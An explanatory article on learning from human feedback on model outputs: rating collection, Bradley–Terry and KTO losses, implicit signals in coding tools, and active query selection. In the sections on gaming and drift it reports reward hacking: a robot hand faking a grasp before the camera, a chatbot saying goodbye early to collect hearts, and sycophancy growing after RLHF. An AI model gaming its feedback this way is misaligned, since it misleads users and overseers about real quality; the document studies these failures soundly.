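# Learning from human feedback on model outputs: how ratings are collected, how queries are chosen, and how the signal drifts from what people want

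## What feedback on model outputs is, and four ways it can go wrong

Feedback on model outputs is what people express about the answers, images or actions an AI model produces, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a choice between two replies, or a complaint in the next message. Developers train the model on these judgements to produce more of what people marked as good and less of what they marked as bad. The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the goal of training comes from people's judgements rather than from a formula an engineer wrote in advance. Developers use RLHF because many goals are easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but most people can tell which of two replies helped them more.

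This assumes that the mark reflects the intent, meaning what the user or developer wants the model to do. It often does, but the model learns from the mark even when it doesn't.

### The feedback cycle

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short program that removes duplicates from a list. The request is the prompt, *x*, and the program is the output, *y*. The program works but scrambles the order of the list, so the user taps the thumbs-down. The service stores a record with three parts, (*x*, *y*, *f*), where *f* is the feedback, here −1. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, similarly formalises feedback as a function that takes an input and one or more outputs and returns a judgement, which in the simplest case is just "good" or "bad". A training run then adjusts the model to fit many such records, the developer releases the new version, and its users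 supply the next records. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a system that uses this kind of cycle to turn user interactions into a new version of its model every five hours.

This kind of feedback is either positive or negative. The label may come from a button, or someone may have to infer it from ordinary conversation. The labelling instructions in *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which builds coding tests from real chats, count a user's confirmation that the code worked as positive, and a correction or a request to repeat as negative. In either case, the label leaves out the reason. The record above shows that this program was a bad answer to this request, but contains nothing about the scrambled order.

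A policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For a chatbot, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*. A reward model is a second model, which developers train on the stored feedback to predict how people would judge an output. Developers use one because people are slow and expensive, while a reward model can score millions of outputs that no person ever reads. They then train the policy to raise those scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because the scores are imperfect.

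On-policy data is feedback on outputs of the current version of the model. In the strict sense, each update uses only outputs of the latest version. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that people who work with language models use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. In active learning, the system chooses which examples people label, using an acquisition rule that scores the candidates. Many products don't use active learning, and the next query is whatever the next user types.

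### From comparisons to scores

A positive or negative rating on its own is relative to what the rater expected, which the rating doesn't record. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed this by having online workers train a virtual dog to walk to a goal. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the worker's group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to +50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved passably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

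Asking people to compare two outputs makes the baseline explicit. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a score *r*(*x*, *y*), which nobody observes directly, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

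If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 raters in 100 should pick the first answer. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore reveal only differences in score, not absolute levels. Lambert adds that the chosen answer need not be correct, since it only had to be preferred to the alternative.

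Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The less probable a choice is under the current scores, the more it changes them, which is useful when the rating is right. In the example, the change in the score difference is proportional to 0.27 if the rater picks the first answer and to 0.73 if the rater picks the second.

### Origins

Active learning aims to reduce the number of human labels needed in machine learning by letting the learner pick the examples most worth labelling. A separate line of work trained agents on human praise and blame. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces that work through TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from a trainer's running approval, and COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues based on their dog experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning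 from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to a Minecraft world that the agent saw only as pixels. Preference-based methods, which learn from comparisons, appeared in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined these ideas. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and an agent trained against the reward model while the comparisons continued. The system kept several reward predictors and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, although on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. The agents nearly matched ordinary training on simulated robot tasks with 700 comparisons, but had mixed results on Atari games with 5,500. Developers of language models later applied the same method to text.

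### Noise, bias, gaming and drift

One can split a rating into three parts:

$$f(x, y) = u(x, y) + b(x, y) + \varepsilon$$

Here *u* is how well the output serves the intent, *b* is an error that depends on the kind of output or prompt, and *ε* is an error that differs at random from one rating to the next and has an average of zero. (For thumbs and comparisons, the same split applies to the score behind the choice.)

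Noise, written *ε*, is accidental error, such as a slip of the thumb or a misread answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for it by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the 73% in the example above becomes about 71%, so raters still pick the better answer most of the time. Disagreement, by contrast, need not involve any error. One user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too long, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

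Bias, *b*, is error that goes in the same direction every time raters judge the same kind of output. For example, raters may consistently prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkwardly worded correct one.

Gaming is behaviour, by the model or by raters, that changes the ratings without serving the intent. A model games its ratings when training moves it towards outputs with a large *b*. The model doesn't need to plan this, because training raises the probability of any output that received a plus. In a 2017 post about the Christiano experiments, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters also game ratings, for instance by deliberately voting down good answers.

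Drift is a growing gap between what the feedback rewards and the intent. In the notation above, the average of *b* over each version's outputs rises from one version to the next. The same episode can involve bias, gaming and drift, because the first two describe where an error comes from and drift describes a trend.

The definitions are easy to apply to a slipped thumb. Four harder cases test them.

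A user may give a chatbot a thumbs-down for correctly refusing a dangerous request. If the user is really disappointed, the rating reports that accurately but is misleading about what the developer wanted. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which extracted about 186,000 judgements from real conversations, calls such ratings noise. By the definition here they are bias, because they all lean against refusing. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only about 572 of them, some 0.3% of the data. When they left these ratings uncorrected, the smaller of their two reward models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy at favouring correct refusals, while its accuracy at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. This suggests a general tilt towards compliance, which random errors in so small a share of the data would be very unlikely to cause.

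*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) seems to conflict with this finding. It looked for refusals behind negative feedback in two large sets of chats and found that the refusal rate barely differed between kinds of feedback. Both findings can be true, because a bias that doesn't show up in the overall figures can still determine what a model learns about one narrow class of prompts. Users also don't always rate the same refusal the same way. In an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an explanation made users more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

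In the second case, a user thanks the assistant for a task it failed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on the day's attempts that users seemed to approve of. In one test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to do the work. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. This is also bias, because the errors always make the feedback too positive. It isn't gaming, because the agent need not have changed its behaviour to earn thanks. It would be drift if training on these attempts made the next version fail more often while users thanked it just as much.

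A user's liking for a flattering wrong answer can involve both bias and gaming. The liking is a bias in the rater, and even a careful rater may have it. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, notes that many such effects come from human tendencies in judgement rather than labelling mistakes. The model's behaviour counts as gaming once training has made it flatter people more because flattery earned positive ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some forms of sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy) grow stronger after RLHF, possibly because the comparison data favour agreeable answers.

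The last case is the clearest example of a model gaming its feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to attract heart reactions. It began saying goodbye mid-conversation, because users tend to leave a heart when they part on good terms. The individual ratings were accurate, since people did like goodbyes at the end of a chat. The error arose in training, which taught the model to say goodbye even when the conversation wasn't over.

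### Why more ratings cure only noise

Suppose *n* people rate the same kind of output, each with a random error of typical size *s*, and all share a bias *b*. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

Only the second term contains *n*. With *s* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, noise and bias contribute equally at 25 ratings. At 10,000 ratings, the typical random error has shrunk to 0.01 but the bias is still 0.2, so the larger sample increases confidence in an estimate that is still biased.

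A reward model learns the bias in the ratings it is trained on. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which examines errors caused by a rater's condition while judging, gives an example in which a bias moves a preference from 50% to 53%. In Bradley–Terry terms, that is a score difference of about 0.12 between two answers that deserve the same score, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce it. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted part of the ratings used to train a model that predicts human scores, and found that random errors of about 3 points did less damage than distortions in a consistent direction, including shifts of at most 2 points.

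A partial exception is a bias peculiar to one rater, which behaves like noise in a large and varied crowd because other people lean other ways. This may partly explain why Peng and colleagues got better reward models from the same amount of data when it came from ten times as many users. Biases that the crowd shares remain, and a dislike of refusals is plausibly one of them. It can also be hard to tell bias from noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some inconsistencies that developers treat as random depend systematically on the conditions of rating, so averaging may not remove them. Asking the same person twice will reveal a slip but not a stable bias, which produces the same answer both times.

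Correcting gaming and drift requires different information, which fresh ratings sometimes supply. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless volleys. More early comparisons would have shown little of this behaviour, because the early agent did not yet play that way. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people see the behaviour and recognise what was wrong. The robot hand was harder to correct, because raters watching from the same camera angle would have kept approving the trick. OpenAI added visual cues to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

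## How users' reactions are captured and turned into a plus or a minus

Christiano and colleagues had contractors judge whatever clips the system showed them. A product's users are busy with something else, and most never rate anything. Developers who want to learn from them therefore have to decide which actions count as a judgement, and whether each one is a plus, a minus or nothing. Many training methods use only the plus or minus.

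Explicit feedback is a rating that someone gives on purpose, such as a thumb or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a judgement that developers infer from behaviour, such as keeping an edit or complaining in the next message. The main forms are these:

| Form | What the service logs | Plus | Minus | Nothing | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or emoji | Prompt, answer, button | Thumbs-up, heart | Thumbs-down | No press | Within seconds, if at all |
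| Side-by-side choice | Prompt, both answers, the choice | Preferred answer | Other answer | Skipped question | Once the user has read both |
| Suggestion in an editor | Nearby code, suggestion, next keystrokes | User accepts it | User ignores it or types something else | No suggestion on screen | Within seconds |
| Surviving edit | The edit and the later state of the file | Edit still there | Edit gone | Too early to check | Hours or days later |
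| Follow-up message | Prompt, answer, next message | Thanks or approval | Complaint or correction | New request, or no further message | With the next message |

### Thumbs and side-by-side choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down converts directly to a plus or a minus, but few users give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured this in Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Their sample covered nine weeks in spring 2025 and 372 developers, each with more than ten requests. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations but rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns, spread over about 2% of conversations. Rating an answer means interrupting the work, and Nam and colleagues think developers have little motivation to do that. Emoji are just as easy to log, but their meaning is less clear. Meta's users, for instance,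 often left a heart as part of a goodbye.

A side-by-side choice produces a plus and a minus for the same prompt, but the service has to generate a second answer and someone has to read it. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe such comparisons as scarce and expensive compared with simple good-or-bad labels. When they needed such labels for their own experiments, they took existing comparisons and gave the preferred answer a plus and the other a minus. This assumes that the preferred answer is good and the other is bad, which they call naive. If both answers are excellent or both are bad, one of them gets the wrong label.

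### Accepted suggestions and surviving edits

Code editors that suggest the next edit collect far more feedback, because the user either takes a suggestion or doesn't, but developers still have to define what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of such a system. The editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. Silence therefore counts as a minus, whereas silence after a chatbot's answer usually isn't counted at all. The rule is reasonable when the user saw the suggestion and kept typing, but it also gives a minus to a good suggestion if the user was answering the phone.

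*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes Cursor Tab, the system that RLinf reproduced, from the keystroke to the next version of the model. Cursor Tab predicts the user's next edit every time the user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers wanted fewer distracting suggestions. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had added a filter for the same problem. According to a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, a small statistical model computed a score from 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to produce fewer bad suggestions.

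In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower this threshold to 10%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

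To train the model, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change in the model would change its average reward. With *f* for the reward and *θ* for the model's adjustable numbers, the estimate rests on this formula:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\big[f \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last term is the direction of change to the model that makes suggestion *y* more probable. An accepted suggestion moves the model 0.75 units in that direction, and a rejected one moves it 0.25 units the other way. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the current version of the model being trained. After one update, the stored reactions are to an older model's suggestions, so Cursor releases the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collects new reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

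The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the purpose of the reward. Neither figure measures whether the accepted code worked.

RLinf had too few real users to repeat the test, so it used another language model to score the completions from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model in the same family with about twenty times as many parameters. This is evidence that the training procedure works, but it doesn't show how good keystrokes are as feedback.

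A user can press Tab and delete the code a minute later, so some developers of coding tools also check whether the code survives. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Cursor tracks whether edits by its coding agent, Composer, persist and whether users send dissatisfied follow-up messages. Waiting longer gives the user more time to find a fault, but the feedback then applies to an older model. With a new version every five hours, an edit removed after two days came from a model that is already several versions old. Users may also delete code for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a change of plan.

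### Follow-up messages

Users who ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons often react in words. "That fixed it" and "you forgot the null case" are both judgements of the previous answer, and a classifier can label the first as a plus and the second as a minus.

Nam and colleagues tried this on the same Cider Chat logs. A language model rated each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and they converted the ratings to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. They applied each score to the answer just before the message and averaged the scores to rate a whole conversation. The classifier often labeled pasted error logs as complaints. Whenever it rated a message negative, they used a second prompt to separate the user's own words from the log, then had the classifier score only those words.

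The method can't score the first message in a conversation, since there is no earlier answer to react to. It therefore misses every conversation with only one message. That leaves about 83% of messages and 67% of conversations. These figures measure where a reaction could appear, and most of the messages contained none. Of all messages, about 75% were neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive. Even so, 8% is more than 13 times the share of turns with a thumb. (Human readers who checked a sample agreed with the automatic label about three times in four.)

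Complaints outnumber praise by about seven to one here. Nam and colleagues suggest this is because users have to point out a mistake to get a better answer, but gain nothing by praising a good one. Conversations with negative sentiment were also longer, at about 10 turns compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones, so the method probably gets most of its signal from dissatisfied users who persist. It gets no signal from the third of conversations that ended after one answer, where some users had what they needed and others may have given up.

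Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train the WildReward reward models. In a first sample of 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, their classifier found 82% neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. For the full dataset they used five levels of satisfaction:

1. Explicit rejection, such as "You didn't answer my question."
2. Error correction, such as "I asked for Python, not C++."
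3. Neutral ambiguity, such as "Okay, next question."
4. Positive engagement, where the user builds on the answer with evident approval.
5. Explicit satisfaction, such as "Thanks, this solves it."

The classifier assigned neutral ambiguity unless there was strong evidence for another level, and Peng and colleagues left the neutral records out of training. They renumbered the other levels from 1 to 4. The reward model then estimates the probability that a user's reaction lies above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3, and adds these probabilities to 1. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the answer scores 2.7. This method, called ordinal regression, uses the order of the levels without assuming equal steps between them, and it doesn't need two answers to the same prompt.

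Before dropping the neutral records, Peng and colleagues relabelled some of them as positive. If a neutral message closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it, they assumed the user was still content. They based this assumption on 20 cases, 90% of which fitted it. The relabelling added about 12,310 records and enlarged the positive group by 29%. When they trained the smaller reward model without these records, its accuracy fell by two points on both chat and mathematics. Its accuracy at favouring correct refusals fell from 90.4% to 68.3%, but at favouring helpful answers to harmless requests it rose from 72.0% to 77.5%.

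By these figures, about 55,000 of the final 186,000 records were positive, or roughly 3 in 10. In the first sample, only about 1 in 18 non-neutral messages were positive. The conversations came from the same collection, so the difference probably reflects the labelling rules much more than the users' mood. Some labels may also reflect the classifier's opinion rather than the user's, because when a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the classifier to judge the answer instead and record positive engagement if it was good or explicit rejection if it was poor.

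Labelling rules also differ between studies. The human readers in the Cider Chat study could count a smooth continuation to the next step as a sign of satisfaction. Peng and colleagues told their classifier not to assume satisfaction just because the user continued with the topic.

### Who stays silent

The people who rate answers usually aren't a random sample of users, because whether someone reacts depends on what they noticed about the answer. If they were a random sample, missing ratings would do little harm.

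In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,000 are right. Users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the right answers and a thumbs-down to 0.2% of them. They notice the error in half of the wrong answers and give 3% of those a thumbs-down. The other half look right to them, so they give 1% of those a thumbs-up, as they do with right answers.

| Answers | Number | Ups | Downs |
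|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,000 | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong, and the user notices | 1,000 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong, and the user doesn't notice | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90 | 46 |

Of the 136 ratings, 90 are positive, so approval is 66%, although accuracy is 80%. Approval is lower because people who notice an error are more likely to rate. If those people gave a thumbs-down only 1% of the time, approval would be 78% for the same answers. A developer who sees only the ratings can't tell which case applies.

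Individual ratings are still informative. Answers with a thumbs-up are right 89% of the time and those with a thumbs-down 35% of the time, compared with 80% for all answers. But the other 11% of thumbs-ups go to errors that nobody notices, which are the hardest to correct. These errors get a thumbs-up as often as right answers do and never get a thumbs-down.

Counting unrated answers as pluses or minuses doesn't solve the problem. If the developer counts all 9,864 of them as good, about 20% of the pluses belong to wrong answers, and if they are all counted as bad, about 80% of the minuses belong to right ones. Silence is useful only when it depends on the answer's quality, as it may when a programmer sees a suggestion and types something else.

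### What a plus or a minus means to the learner

Researchers who trained robots and simulated animals with human praise had to decide how a learner should use a plus or minus. They developed three interpretations of it: a reward to collect, a comment on current behaviour, and a message about what the teacher wants.

TAMER, the system Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, learns to predict how much praise each action would get in the current situation and takes the action with the highest prediction. A reward-maximising learner would instead accept a few scoldings now if they led to more praise later. Knox and Stone thought this was the wrong way to use human feedback, because a trainer who praises an action has usually already considered where it leads, so the learner doesn't need to add up future praise. When the trainer does nothing, TAMER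 learns nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have left.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. They asked 39 online workers to train virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each worker watched 24 dogs take a single step each and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up the feedback for a six-step loop that went along the path, back through the garden and round to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 workers, with an average of +1.20. With a positive total, a dog that only maximized reward would have circled forever instead of entering the house.

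Most of the workers understood that the dogs wanted praise: 92% said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days and could watch it improve. They praised correct steps less as it got better, but 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total on the last day.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, extended this to people who trained working learning algorithms, and again found a strong tendency to use feedback as a message. Their message-reading learner considers every behaviour *π*\* that the teacher might want. It starts with a prior probability for each and updates it with all the feedback so far:

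$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *f* the feedback. Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher who wanted *π*\* would have reacted that way. Praise for a step towards the house makes "go to the house" more probable, and more praise for the same step adds evidence without creating a reason to repeat it. The method's weakness is that it needs a correct model of how teachers react. In the 2015 experiment, 17 of the 39 workers mostly praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, but another 17 praised dogs for being on the path even when the dogs were walking away from the house. A learner designed for the first style would misinterpret feedback from people who use the second.

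Ho and colleagues point out that the reward and message interpretations lead to the same behaviour for a single choice. They lead to different behaviour when one action sets up the next. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no feedback loop to exploit, but a long conversation gives it many chances to collect feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH on the remaining interpretation, in which a sign is a comment relative to current behaviour. They model feedback as the advantage of an action:

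$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage is *Q* − *V*, where *Q* is the long-run value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following policy *π*, and *V* is the average value of what the policy would do there. Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3. For a dog that normally takes the worst route, the middle route has an advantage of +1. For a dog that has mastered the best route, it has an advantage of −1. As a dog adopts a good action, its average rises to match that action's value and the advantage shrinks to zero, which fits the way trainers reduce their praise.

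COACH uses the same update as the formula for Cursor Tab, with the trainer's feedback in place of *f*. A trainer responds 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, while the robot in the COACH experiments made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a button press refers to a decision some 6 to 24 steps back. COACH therefore assigns the feedback to an earlier step. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the basic update reaches a local optimum if the feedback matches the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found, in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), that COACH can still learn the wrong behaviour, whether the feedback follows the advantage, a fixed reward or the target policy. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

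If chatbot users also judge answers against what they have come to expect, old logs become misleading. The same answer might earn a plus from users of a weak model and a minus from users of a better one. This is another reason to train on reactions to the current version. Under any of these interpretations, a minus also doesn't show what the learner should have done instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* notes that the learner still has to find the best action by trial and error.

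### Learning from unpaired signs: the KTO loss

The Bradley–Terry model needs two answers to the same prompt, but a thumb usually refers to one answer on its own. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) for this kind of data. The name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model. With *f* = +1 for a plus and −1 for a minus, as Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write it, and with the original weights put back in, the loss for one record is

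$$\ell(x,y,f) = \lambda_f\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. The terms are as follows:

- *r*<sub>θ</sub> compares the model in training, *π*<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen reference model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, which is normally the model as it was before this training. It is zero if the answer is as probable as before, positive if it has become more probable and negative if it has become less so.
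- *z*₀ is the reference point. It is the average of *r*<sub>θ</sub> over the answers that the current model would give, and so measures how far the model has moved overall.
- *σ* is the logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. It keeps the loss between 0 and *λ*.
- *β* sets how quickly the loss levels off. A value of 0.1 works well in most cases.
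- *λ* is a weight, with one value for pluses and another for minuses.

With *β* = 0.1, *z*₀ = 0 and both weights at 1, the loss before training is 0.5 for either sign, because *r*<sub>θ</sub> is 0. If training raises *r*<sub>θ</sub> to 20, the loss falls to 0.12 for an answer with a plus and rises to 0.88 for one with a minus. A long answer can reach 20 because *r*<sub>θ</sub> adds up over all its words. Minimising the loss therefore makes an answer with a plus more probable and an answer with a minus less probable.

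The reference point discourages broad shifts in behaviour. If the model raises the probability of a liked answer through such a shift, *z*₀ rises too and the loss hardly falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the model therefore has to learn what makes the answer good. Calculating *z*₀ exactly would be slow, so they approximate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging *r*<sub>θ</sub> over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. Without the reference point, the trained model scored 4.0 points lower on a set of school mathematics problems.

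KTO also responds differently to surprising ratings. Under Bradley–Terry, a choice changes the scores more when it is less expected, whereas a KTO record has the most influence when *r*<sub>θ</sub> equals *z*₀. Its influence falls by more than half at a distance of 20 and almost disappears at 50. A plus on an answer that the model has made very improbable therefore changes little. This protects the model from some mislabelled records, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples that it needs.

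The experiments compared KTO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy directly on pairs. KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. One test kept only one answer per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data, and KTO still did better than DPO. This is good evidence that a model can learn from unpaired plus and minus signs, but weaker evidence about thumbs from a live product. The signs in these experiments came from comparison datasets, where whoever made the comparison had judged both answers and nobody had scrolled past without rating.

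The weights compensate for unequal numbers of pluses and minuses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight of the pluses is 1 to 1.5 times that of the minuses, or less where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language. In the Cider Chat follow-ups, with seven minuses for every plus, each plus would count 7 to 10.5 times as much as a minus. In the invented example, with 90 ups and 46 downs, each minus would count about 1.3 to 2 times as much as a plus. Weighting would still treat the ten wrong answers with a thumbs-up as good and leave out the 9,864 unrated answers.

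## Choosing which outputs to ask people about

In active learning, the system chooses which outputs people judge, instead of learning only from the answers users happen to rate. The aim is to need fewer judgements, since many teach a model almost nothing. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. A choice between the answers "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." shows only which wording the rater prefers, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." shows how the comment should be read.

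Results from three 2026 studies differ on how much active selection helps. Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results of 200,000. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, matched or beat standard ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues, found that active selection had no consistent advantage over random choice. All three studies used software in place of human raters.

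### From candidates to a query

An active learner repeats the same five steps. The numbers here come from Asghari and colleagues, whose system asks for comparisons:

1. **Generate candidates.** The system takes 64 prompts and samples 16 answers to each from the current policy.
2. **Estimate uncertainty.** For every pair of answers to a prompt, 100 reward models each predict the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other.
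3. **Score.** The acquisition rule gives each of the 120 possible pairs a score.
4. **Ask.** The rater compares the pair with the highest score.
5. **Update.** The system adjusts the reward models and the policy to fit the new choices, then moves on to the next 64 prompts.

Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks, called heads, to one shared language model, because training 100 separate reward models of this size would take far too much compute. The heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters. Each head starts from different random values and includes a part that training never changes. Their scores should therefore converge for kinds of answers that raters have often judged and still differ for unfamiliar ones.

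Melikidze and colleagues use a similar ensemble, with two additions to its training. One pulls each head towards its own random starting point, so that the heads don't all converge on the same solution. The other keeps the scores centred on zero, because a constant offset between heads would otherwise look like uncertainty. Only differences between scores matter under the Bradley–Terry model, so two heads could make identical predictions even if one scores every answer 5 points higher.

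### Ignorance and disagreement between people

Suppose four reward models each predict the probability that a user will approve an output. For output A, all four predict 0.5. For output B, they predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but only B is worth asking about, because the models disagree on it.

The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is its entropy, in bits:

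$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

*H*(*p*) is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5, about 0.47 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0 when the answer is certain. Entropy sampling picks the output with the highest *H*(*p̄*), where *p̄* is the average prediction. A and B both score 1 bit, so this rule ranks them equally.

Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which of its *K* models was right:

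$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

For A this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For B it is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

Only a label for B would help the learner decide which models to trust. All four models gave A the same probability, so neither approval nor rejection of A would favour one model over another. If a user approves B, the models that predicted 0.9 become nine times as credible as those that predicted 0.1, and the weighted prediction for B rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A rejection would lower it to 0.18.

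The uncertainty about B comes from a lack of data, so more labels can resolve it. Users may be split on A, for example because it is a long answer that half of them find too long, and more labels would only confirm the split. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric. Asghari and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty with the variance of the predictions, which is 0 for A and 0.16 for B.

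*AERO* (2026), a method that sends some comparisons to an expensive rater and labels others with its own reward models, uses the distinction to filter pairs. It averages the entropies of the separate heads and discards any pair whose average is above a threshold. The average is 1 bit for A and 0.47 bits for B, so a threshold of 0.8 would remove A and keep B.

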